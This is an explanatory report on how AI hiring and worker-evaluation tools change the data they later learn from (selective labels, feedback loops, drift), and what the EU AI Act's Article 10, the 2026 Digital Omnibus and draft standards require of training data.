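# Legal data-quality requirements for AI systems whose use changes the data

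## How selection tools produce the data they later learn from

A selection tool is software that scores job applicants or employees to help an employer decide whom to interview, hire, promote or train. Most newer tools use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past applicants or employees and applies them to new ones. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment and worker evaluation as high-risk uses, which carry the Act's main duties, and requires the data for them to be sufficiently representative. Data are representative when their relevant statistical properties match those of a stated target population.

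Once an employer uses a selection tool, the tool's scores help determine who applies, who is hired and who is promoted. The next version learns from these people's records. It is unclear whether a developer can meet a duty to use representative data when its own product keeps changing that data.

A hypothetical firm receives 1,000 applications a year and hires 100 people. Group A, with conventional careers, and Group B, with unconventional ones, send 500 applications each. Group B includes people who changed trade or returned to work after years of caring for a relative. Half of each group, or 250 people, would do well in the job. Nobody at the firm knows this, so it buys a selection tool.

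### Data, labels and drift

To build the tool, a developer collects examples of past candidates. Each example has features, which are the facts an employer knows when deciding (schooling, job titles, test scores), and a label, which is the outcome the tool should predict, such as a good review after one year. The model is the mathematical rule that turns features into a score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the rule, called parameters, until the scores fit the labels.

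Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines categories of data by their use. Training data are used to fit the system's parameters. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune settings that training does not adjust, partly to catch overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and performs badly on new ones. Testing data are used to check performance independently before the system goes on the market. Input data are what the system receives in use, which in the example is a new application. The article also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Here, the software vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Because testing takes place before the sale, testing data cannot reflect how the new tool later affects the firm's applicants.

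Selection tools often learn from a rough label. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications that went through pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games. For each job, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random profiles in its database. The label therefore recorded whether someone already worked for the client in that role, rather than how well they did the job. On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". Because a position drew about 2,400 applications, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the ones marked this way again. If a client later rebuilds such a model from its newer staff, many of them will be people the old model let through.

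The data distribution is how often each combination of characteristics and outcomes occurs in a population. If we look only at group and ability, a quarter of the firm's applicants are in group A and would do well, a quarter are in A and would not, and group B splits the same way. The distribution may be quite different among the 100 hires, and different again among everyone in the region who could do the job. A claim that data are representative therefore means little until someone specifies the population.

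Once a model is deployed, meaning used on real people, the distribution of the data can change. This change is called drift. Some drift has nothing to do with the tool, such as when a recession sends the firm more experienced applicants or a training college opens nearby. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift, and uses the term performative drift when the model's own predictions cause the change. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change but cannot distinguish between the two. The usual remedy is retraining, which fits the model again on recent data, also without regard to what caused the change.

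In practice both kinds tend to arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time $t$ as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\theta$ is the deployed model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that its deployment produces, and $P_t$ is a distribution that outside forces set. The weight $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the outside part. Suppose the tool's influence alone would push group B down to 30% of applicants, outside forces alone would keep it at 50%, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.25. Then group B makes up 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35% of the pool. The firm would see the same 35% if the tool's influence alone led to 20% and $\alpha_t$ were 0.5, so it cannot tell from applicant counts how much of the fall the tool caused. To find out, someone has to vary what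 the tool does and observe how the pool changes.

### Three ways a tool changes its data

The tool determines whose outcomes the firm observes. Of the firm's 1,000 applicants, 100 are hired and reviewed at the end of the year, while the other 900 leave features without a label. Outcome data that exist only for the people a decision let through are called selective labels. In the standard example, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) also uses, a re-arrest or missed hearing can enter the data only for defendants whom a judge has released. In hiring, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening model for a Fortune 500 firm and kept updating it with the results of the applicants it chose, but they could do so only for applicants the firm had interviewed. In performance evaluation, a tool may score every employee's promise as a manager, but the firm will see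 management results only from those it promotes.

Human recruiters leave the same gap, but they disagree with each other. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, applications went to screeners at random and some screeners were much more lenient than others, so an applicant whom one would have rejected sometimes got an interview from another, and the outcome was recorded. A pymetrics model returns the same result for the same gameplay every time, and Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company. This gives applicants fewer chances to be interviewed after one rejection, so there are fewer labels for the sort of person the model rejects.

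A tool also changes the outcomes of the people it scores. *Ground(less) Truth* calls these changes intervention effects and treats them separately from selective labels. The decision affects the outcome, and the data show only what happened under the decision actually made. In performance evaluation, for example, an employee with a low score may miss a training place, fall behind the colleagues who got one, and earn a low rating the next year that seems to confirm the first score. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of those who applied to ten positions through pymetrics got "do not recommend" from all ten, more than independent decisions would have produced. A long run of rejections can mean a long spell out of work. It is plausible, though conjectural, that the person's skills then fade and they do worse in their next job.

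A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients likely to return soon after discharge. The flag prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction then looks like a false alarm in the data. An employer will collect similar data if it uses a tool to identify staff about to resign and then offers them raises. Accuracy measured while a tool is in use can therefore overstate or understate how good the model is.

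Finally, people respond to the tool before it scores them. Some stop applying. If few applicants from group B hear back, their friends and former colleagues may not apply, and next year's 1,000 applications may no longer be split evenly between the groups. Others change how they present themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a simulation in which a language model picked four finalists from ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with summaries the model had written for the same candidates. An unbiased model would have picked two of each on average, but the models tested favoured their own text, which gives applicants a reason to write with whatever model the employer uses.

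*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The monthly counts bunched at the threshold, and 31% of the queries were repeated or off-task. The target was a simple count that involved no model, but a firm might train a rating tool on such counts. Employees may feel similar pressure without a formal target. Fortune (2026) reported that several Amazon employees believed managers were watching their AI usage, even though the company had told staff it would not figure in performance reviews.

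Unlike the other effects, selective labels distort the firm's records without changing the applicants, so better records could in principle correct the problem. When the tool affects what people achieve, or who applies and how, the population itself has changed, even though the records may be accurate.

### The published classification of feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives or learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest classification of such loops, using the language of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with processes that change over time. It represents decision-making as a chain. A person enters from a population, with real characteristics that bear on the decision. The decision-maker measures some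 features, a model turns them into a prediction, and a decision follows. The decision-maker later measures an outcome, and the features and outcome may be added to the data for the next model. The decision can act back on five links of this chain, which gives five loops.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In the example firm | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pool | Group B sends fewer applications | Representation |
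| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A high scorer gets a mentor and becomes more skilled | Historical |
| Feature | The characteristics as measured | Applicants reword their résumés to suit the tool | Measurement |
| ML model | The data for training and validation | Only the 100 hires add a review to the data | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anybody records it | A high scorer gets the easy clients and sells more | Measurement |

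Selective labels correspond to the ML model loop. Changed outcomes correspond to the outcome and individual loops, and changes in who applies and how they present themselves correspond to the sampling and feature loops. The fit is not exact, because people can respond to a tool by really improving. A career changer who takes a serious course changes a real characteristic, whereas one who only rewrites the résumé changes a measurement. Pagan and colleagues call loops that run through such deliberate responses adversarial. The later version of their paper, in Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), makes clear that the term does not imply malice. It also adds an adversarial form of the ML model loop, in which a group of people coordinate what they put into the training data to steer the next model.

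The last column of the table uses three terms. Representation bias is a mismatch between the data and the population. Measurement bias occurs when features or labels measure the real quality less accurately for some people than for others. Historical bias occurs when the data describe the world correctly but the world reflects earlier unfair decisions, which makes it hard to address with a law about representative data. If the firm's tool has kept group B out of training for five years, an accurate survey of the firm's staff will show group B with fewer skills.

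Feedback does not always make things worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decided whether to recommend a certain video. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed there. In the feature version, the model at first underestimated one group's interest, but the clicks that followed its recommendations fully corrected the error. In the ML model version, predictions for one group soon became accurate, while those for the other stayed poor for a long time and recovered only because random noise occasionally led the model to recommend the video to one of its members. The researchers chose the rules of these toy models, so the results show what each loop can do under those rules. Evidence is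 needed to establish how strong any loop is in a real firm.

A provider that never retrains avoids only part of this problem. Selective labels can't affect a new model if there isn't one, but they still distort any later check of the old model against the firm's own records. Pagan and colleagues point out that an effect on outcomes forms a loop only if somebody uses those outcomes again. The effect can occur without a loop, however. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines the data distribution, including both features and labels, as dependent on which model is in use, whether or not anyone retrains it. Suppose the firm keeps one fixed model for five years, and by the end group B sends 300 applications out of 1,000 where it used to send 500. The training data matched the applicant pool in the first year but no longer match it in the fifth, even though the data haven't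 changed.

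## What the EU AI Act requires of training data

The wording of the EU AI Act determines whether it matters legally that the training data no longer match the fifth year's applicants. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules on data are in Article 10. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of that article and postponed its application to providers of hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Authorities therefore cannot yet enforce Article 10 against such a tool. Any interpretation of it rests on the text, the recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and help to interpret them), and draft guidance and commentary.

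### Which employment tools the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4 covers employment. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, these systems are classed as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work.

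Under point 4(a), the European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, lists a tool that ranks applicants and gives recruiters a top five, and one that scores answers in an online assessment. Under point 4(b), it lists a scheduler that gives the best shifts to the workers it rates highest, and a tutoring platform that suspends teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The example firm's tool falls under 4(a) when it ranks applicants and under 4(b) when it rates staff for promotion.

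The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool only by the purpose its provider intends, so a hiring tool stays in the high-risk category even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them from their personal data. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include one that schedules interviews and one that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database. The draft guidelines also treat components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a vendor could not exempt a CV parser that feeds a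 ranking model.

Some tools outside the Act's high-risk category still affect the data that high-risk tools use. The Commission places a program that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy outside point 4(a), because the candidate controls it. It also excludes advertising that promotes an employer without naming a job. The CV program can change how applicants look on paper and the advertising can change who applies, but neither carries any duty under Article 10. The provider of the selection tool has to deal with these changes in the data.

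### The wording of Article 10

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording, which includes the July 2026 changes. Paragraph 2 requires the provider's working practices to suit the system's intended purpose. Four of its eight items are directly relevant to data that a tool has influenced.

Item (d) requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A vendor that trains on a client's current staff, as pymetrics did, assumes that holding the job is a fair sign of doing it well, and would have to state that assumption. Item (f) requires the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This is the only reference to feedback in Article 10, and recital 67 uses the term "feedback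 loops" for it. Item (g) requires suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found under item (f). Item (h) requires the provider to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them.

A provider could do all of this diligently and still end up with poor data. Paragraph 3 therefore imposes requirements on the training, validation and testing data sets themselves, and qualifies those requirements differently.

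| Property of the data | Qualifier in paragraph 3 |
|---|---|
| Relevant | None |
| Representative | "sufficiently" |
| Free of errors | "to the best extent possible" |
| Complete | "to the best extent possible" |
| Statistical properties | "appropriate", and for groups of people "where applicable" |

The first four properties apply in view of the system's intended purpose. Under the qualifier "to the best extent possible", a provider that has done all it can has met the duty even if errors remain. "Sufficiently" sets a threshold, possibly a modest one, that the data must meet however much effort the provider has made.

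The 900 applicants the firm turned away have no performance reviews. If their missing labels make the data incomplete, the provider only has to make its best effort to fill the gap. If the missing labels make the data unrepresentative of applicants, the provider has to reach the threshold even if the gap is hard to fill. The Act's wording allows both descriptions, and much of the dispute about whether anyone can comply depends on which one is right.

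The Commission prints a non-binding summary above the article. It leaves out both qualifiers and states that data sets must be representative and free of errors, so anyone who relied on it would think the duty is stricter than it is.

Recital 67 extends the list of properties to the labels (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*). This matters for selection tools because their features are often accurate while their labels are doubtful. For example, a data set could have the right mix of applicants and correct job titles, but if one manager supplied the labels, the model could still learn that manager's tendency to rate generously.

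Paragraph 3 also allows a provider to meet these requirements with a combination of data sets. Suppose the firm hired 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, though its applicants were split evenly between the groups. The vendor adds the records of 60 group B employees from another client, so the combined set has 80 people from each group, the same proportions as the applicant pool. But if managers at the other client give higher ratings, the model will learn the difference between employers as a difference between groups. The vendor would have to catch this under paragraph 2, when it states what its labels measure.

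Paragraph 4 also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to work, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. For example, a tool for hiring nurses in Portugal could not rely on records of American sales staff, however numerous.

### Representative of whom, when, in what and how closely

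Data can only be representative of some population, at some time, in some characteristics and to some degree. Article 10 defines the population in broad terms and largely leaves the provider to decide the time, characteristics and degree.

The population is the "persons or groups of persons in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used. For the firm's hiring tool, these are its applicants, not its hires or everyone in the region who could do the job. The provider has some control over who is included, because the draft guidelines equate intended use with the purpose the provider defines. A vendor that markets its tool for call-centre recruitment in one country has a narrower population to match than one that offers it for any job in Europe. The text leaves unclear whether the population includes people who would have applied if earlier applicants like them had heard back.

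Article 10 gives no date by which the data must meet its requirements. Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk system must conform when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. That date determines when the provider must be able to show that the data are good enough, but not which year's applicants the data must resemble. The firm's data matched its applicants in the first year, when group B sent 500 of the 1,000 applications, but no longer did in the fifth, when it sent 300. A provider that checked the data at the time of sale would have passed. Other provisions of the Act, including Articles 9, 15(4), 43(4) and 72, impose duties after that point.

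Paragraph 3 is no clearer about the characteristics, because it asks for appropriate statistical properties without listing them. The examination for bias in paragraph 2 gives a partial answer, because it refers to discrimination prohibited by EU law, which protects grounds including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. An unconventional career, which defines group B, is not a protected ground. But group B includes people who returned to work after caring for a relative, and if more of them are women than men, a tool that marks them down may discriminate indirectly by sex.

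Checking characteristics one at a time can also mislead. Suppose a training set has 1,000 records, 500 from each of two groups, and half of all the records show good performance. Both proportions match the firm's applicants exactly, and in reality half of each group would perform well. But if 350 of the good performers in the training set are in group A and 150 are in group B, a model trained on it will learn that people in A are more than twice as likely to do well, because the set misrepresents the relationship between group and outcome.

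The Act gives no number or test for how closely a data set must match the applicant pool to be "sufficiently" representative. Statistics can help a little. A random sample of 100 applicants from an evenly split pool will contain between 40 and 60 people from group B about 95% of the time, so a set with 20 of them is cause for concern and a set with 42 is not. But a proportionate set can still contain too few people from a small group. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, a proportionate set of 1,000 contains 20 of them. If the tool wrongly rejects 5 of those 20, its true error rate for the minority could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 49%. A provider may then need one data set that mirrors the applicant pool and another with many more members of the minority, a combination that paragraph 3 permits.

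### Tools that use a language model without training it

Everything so far concerns a provider that trains its own model. Many newer recruitment tools instead send CVs to a general-purpose language model that another company has built, with instructions on how to judge them. Paragraph 6 of Article 10 provides that for the development of high-risk systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", the requirements of paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 apply only to the testing data. (The Commission's summary obscures this too, since it applies the requirements to all data sets, even without model training.)

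Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with the developers and compliance staff of an Italian bank. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores each candidate against the job and produces a shortlist from which a human recruiter chooses. It uses a third-party model with no further training. Punzi and colleagues wrote a toolkit of 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions to help a provider check such a system against the Act. The toolkit's items on Article 10 concern only testing data.

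This approach fits the most natural reading of paragraph 6, on which the recruitment vendor develops the system and trains nothing. But the system depends on a language model that someone trained on an enormous body of text, so one could argue that it does use techniques involving training and that paragraph 1 therefore applies to the training data. The difficulty with this stricter reading is that the vendor cannot inspect those data. Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act entitles the vendor only to fairly general documentation from the model's developer, while the authorities receive the detailed kind. The vendor is still responsible for the finished system's compliance. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and help the vendor needs, but how much the vendor gets will depend on each company's bargaining power.

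If the narrower reading holds, a vendor can avoid the training-data duty by using a different technique for the same task, even though the effects on the people it scores may be much the same. In one borderline case, a vendor includes descriptions of ten successful past employees in its instructions to the model. These examples influence the scores much as training data would, but they do not change the model's parameters, so the duty does not cover them on a literal reading of the Act's definition of training data.

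Punzi and colleagues show that the testing duty still covers much of the feedback problem. They ask the provider what pool of applicants it expects, whether each group's share of the test data is proportionate to the actual or expected pool, and whether the sample is still large enough when divided by group. They also ask whether shortlists feed later data sets, whether rejected candidates systematically drop out of future data, how often the provider reviews the data for drift, and whether the test data allow for applicants who write with AI tools. Finally, they ask whether the provider considered a version of the system with training, and why it decided against it.

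The toolkit sets no threshold for a good answer to any of these questions, and it has not yet been evaluated with real users. Test data also need labels, and selective labels distort a test just as they distort training.

### Inputs and outputs

A provider that fully complies with Article 10 may still sell a tool that treats groups unequally. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, argues that Article 10 governs a system's training, validation and testing data but does not directly govern its outputs. On this analysis, the Act regulates biased outputs only in Article 15(4), which covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. General equality law, such as the EU directives on race and on employment, still governs discrimination in the outputs of other high-risk systems.

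Suppose the example firm's training data contain both groups in equal numbers, with accurate reviews, but job titles predict performance less well for group B because its members changed trades. The model will give fewer people in B a high score, even though just as many of them would do well. The vendor could defend its data under Article 10. A rejected applicant who suspects indirect sex discrimination would have to rely on equality law, which lets an employer justify a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

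Meding finds several further gaps. The Act never defines "bias", which computer scientists use in many senses. Most established fairness measures compare a model's outputs across groups, so they do not directly apply to a duty about input data. Researchers have done much less work on measuring bias in the data alone. The provider must also judge whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to discrimination, which is hard to predict for a large model. A provider that tests its product before sale may not know the setting in which an employer will use it.

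The division between inputs and outputs is probably less sharp than this. A provider can hardly judge whether a bias in its data is "likely" to lead to discrimination without running the model and looking at the scores. Paragraph 2(f) also refers to feedback, which makes the outputs of an earlier version part of the examination because they have become inputs to the next. Meding's account also places the duty of representativeness in paragraph 2(d), which concerns assumptions, and does not deal with paragraph 3, which contains that duty. The main point still holds, because Article 10 makes a provider look at outputs in order to judge its data but sets no rule that the outputs themselves must meet.

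### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes changes concerning dates, older systems and the use of sensitive personal data. It does not change the employment uses in Annex III or paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Article 10, so the duty of representativeness remains the same.

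The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include employment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance far more expensive.

Systems already on the market get a more lasting concession. The Act applies to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that this rule applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy, so a vendor may keep selling the same unchanged product to new customers. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.) If the example firm's vendor put its tool on the market in 2026 and never altered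 the design, Article 10 would not apply to it, even if the firm's applicants came to differ greatly from the training data. Improving the tool may bring it under the Act, so vendors have some reason to leave old models unchanged.

The Omnibus also deleted Article 10(5) and moved its content to a new Article 4a. EU data protection law tightly restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. However, a provider may need such data to detect bias. For example, it can't check whether disabled applicants are missing from its data without knowing who is disabled. Article 4a(1) permits the provider of a high-risk system to use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must limit reuse, control access, keep the data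 from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended.

Article 4a(2) now gives a similar permission to deployers, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems, without obliging anyone to use it. This could help especially with feedback, because the deployer sees who applies each year. The lawmakers justified the extension partly by arguing that biases can result from what deployers do. But two of the conditions are poorly suited to a changing population. An employer that collects its applicants' ethnic origin under this article apparently cannot pass the information to the vendor, which must examine the training data. The employer must also delete the information once it has corrected a bias, which will make it hard to tell three years later whether the bias has come back.

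Article 4a already applies, before the data duties do, so that providers can prepare. Punzi and colleagues' toolkit still cites the old Article 10(5), but the conditions it lists are now in Article 4a.

### The draft standards on data sets and bias

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. A standard legally becomes harmonised when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that takes another approach must itself show that the approach meets the requirements.

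The EU AI Act does not require anyone outside the company to check an employment tool before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an independent body. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so it is the first to judge whether its data are "sufficiently" representative. Meding regards it as an open question whether self-assessment protects people's rights well enough.

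The draft standard on data sets is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Work on it began in September 2024, according to the project entry in *Artificial Intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes the standard's scope as including metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The standard could therefore specify how closely data must match a population. It is less likely to specify which population, because representativeness is measured against a target that someone has already chosen.

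James Davenport convenes the working group responsible for the June 2025 draft, which he outlines in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft has chapters on governance, raw data, annotations (which include labels), and the release, maintenance and use of data sets. The chapter on maintenance also covers retiring a data set, so a rule for data that a tool's own use has made obsolete would naturally belong there. For removing bias from data and annotations, the outline refers to a separate standard, prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. Davenport also asks for help with standardising phrases such as "strictly necessary", one of the conditions for using sensitive data.

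Both standards are still drafts. A 2026 overview by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists five major published documents from the responsible committee, and neither standard is among them. The list includes a technical report on data governance, which offers guidance but gives no presumption of conformity, and a standard for providers' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when they also comment on it, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A standard approved this way could give providers a presumption of conformity before known objections to it have been addressed.

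Official guidance is also incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted in May that the Commission's draft guidelines covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties was still to come. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to have such support ready in good time before December 2027, but sets no deadline for guidelines on Article 10. Until the standards or the guidelines arrive, the vendor of a hiring tool has to choose its own target population, measure and tolerance, and defend them in the technical documentation the Act requires.

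## People who are turned away leave no outcome data

The vendor's data contain outcomes only for people the firm hired, whichever population and tolerance the vendor chooses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) defines selective labels as those where the decision-makers' own choices determine which outcomes are observed. Each applicant has recorded features $x$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the person would do well in the job and 0 if not. The decision $t$ is 1 if the firm hires the person and 0 if it does not. The firm observes $y$ only when $t=1$. It wants to know $P(y=1\mid x)$, the chance that an applicant with features $x$ would do well, but it can estimate only $P(y=1\mid x,\,t=1)$, the chance among those it hired, from its data. The two are equal only if, among people with the same recorded features, the hiring decision is unrelated to how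 well they would do.

In the example firm, half of the applicants in each group would do well. Over the past two years, before the firm had a tool, its recruiters hired 180 people from group A and 20 from group B. Of these, 90 from group A (50%) and 8 from group B (40%) did well. Group B's lower rate is due to bad luck. If 20 people each have an even chance of doing well, 8 or fewer will do so about one time in four.

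The firm rejected 980 people from group B in those two years, so no year-end reviews exist for them. This differs from ordinary under-sampling, which a collector can fix by gathering more of the existing records.

Selective labels also differ from wrong labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* uses the term label noise for recorded labels that differ from the truth, and treats bias in who enters the sample separately. The firm's 200 reviews may all be accurate. Some developers, though, create wrong labels by filling in missing ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) models data in which everyone who was not tested counts as negative, and Li and colleagues report that a common approach in hiring is to treat every applicant without an interview as a failure. If the vendor did this with the 2,000 applicants, group A's success rate would be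 90 of 1,000, or 9%, and group B's would be 8 of 1,000, or 0.8%. The gap between 50% and 40% would become an elevenfold difference, mostly because of whom the recruiters chose.

Drift is also a separate problem, because the file in this example is misleading from the first day even though ability stays at 50% in both groups throughout.

### How one unlucky sample becomes permanent

Suppose the vendor builds a tool that ranks applicants by their group's success rate in this file. (A real tool would use many features, and might infer group membership from job titles or career gaps.) The firm follows the ranking and hires all 100 of next year's staff from group A. About 50 of them do well, so A's success rate stays at about 50%, while B's stays at 8 of 20 because no one from B was hired. Group B's share of the records falls from 10% (20 of 200) to about 7% (20 of 300).

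If the vendor trains only on the latest 200 hires, as it might to keep up with drift, group B will vanish from the data after two years, leaving the tool with no evidence about half the applicants. If the vendor keeps every record, the 40% estimate will last indefinitely, because the firm will hire no one else from group B and so will get no data that could correct it. Retraining will then produce the same ranking every year. Research on performative prediction calls such a model stable, even though here it is wrong about group B.

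If B's early results had been too good by chance, later hiring would have corrected the estimate. Suppose 12 of the 20 had done well. The tool would have ranked B first, and the firm would have hired 100 people from B. If 50 of those had done well, B's rate would have dropped to 62 of 120, or 52%. An underestimate isn't corrected this way, because the firm stops hiring from the group and gathers no more evidence about it.

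A vendor worried about Article 10 might give each B record more weight, so that group B makes up half the data, as it does half the applicants. With 20 B records against 180 others, each B record would count nine times. The weighted data would match the applicant pool's group proportions, but B's success rate would still be 40% (72 of 180), because weighting only repeats the same 8 successes and 12 failures. Those 20 results are consistent with any true rate from about 19% to 64%, and anyone who reads the weighted B records as 180 people will think the estimate is much more certain than that.

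### The runaway-loop model

The firm's data deteriorate quickly because the firm follows the ranking strictly, but a system that leaves more to chance can also go wrong. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends patrols to places where past records show the most crime, and names hiring tools as a similar case.

Their model represents recorded crimes as coloured balls in an urn, red for area A and black for area B. One officer covers both areas. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and visits the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A and $\lambda_B$ in area B, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. An area with more recorded crime is therefore more likely to be visited, and only visits can add to its record.

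When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial counts of red and black balls. The same mathematics would apply to a firm whose tool learned to recognise current staff, as the pymetrics models did, if the chance of a new hire coming from each group matched that group's share of the records. If the records started with 180 people in A and 20 in B, there would be a 95% chance that A's long-run share fell between about 85% and 94%, even if the groups were equal.

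When the crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. If the urn holds $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

If $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$, this is always higher than the current share of red balls, so the share keeps rising towards 100%. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the model ends up sending every patrol to the 11% area.

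Crimes that residents report enter the record without a patrol, which weakens the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use that called for sending 56.7% of patrols to one of them. When the data came only from patrols, that area eventually received every patrol. Giving reported crimes equal weight reduced the error, though the model's formula still gives that area about 60% of patrols. A hiring firm has few such independent reports because it rarely learns how a rejected applicant did elsewhere.

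The researchers correct for this by discarding records from an area in proportion to how often patrols go there. If the officer goes to area A 90% of the time, the software's operator drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With this change, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares. The method is equivalent to weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of collection, a standard technique in survey statistics. In the example firm, recruiters hired 18% of A's applicants and 2% of B's, so inverse weights would give exactly the half-and-half file described above. The weights would correct the error of mistaking many hires for high ability, but not the error from an unlucky sample of 20. Once the firm hires nobody from B, it has no records from B to weight.

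### Inferring the outcomes nobody saw

Weighting assumes that everyone the firm turned away had some chance of being hired, and that the recruiters did not act on relevant information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single value for a model's performance when both assumptions hold. When the decision-maker had information missing from the data, the paper derives only a range of possible values, and only for some measures of error.

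Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the first is rarely reasonable, because the people whom experts find easiest to reject never appear in the labelled data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, show how the second can fail. If a hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome, ignoring it makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading.

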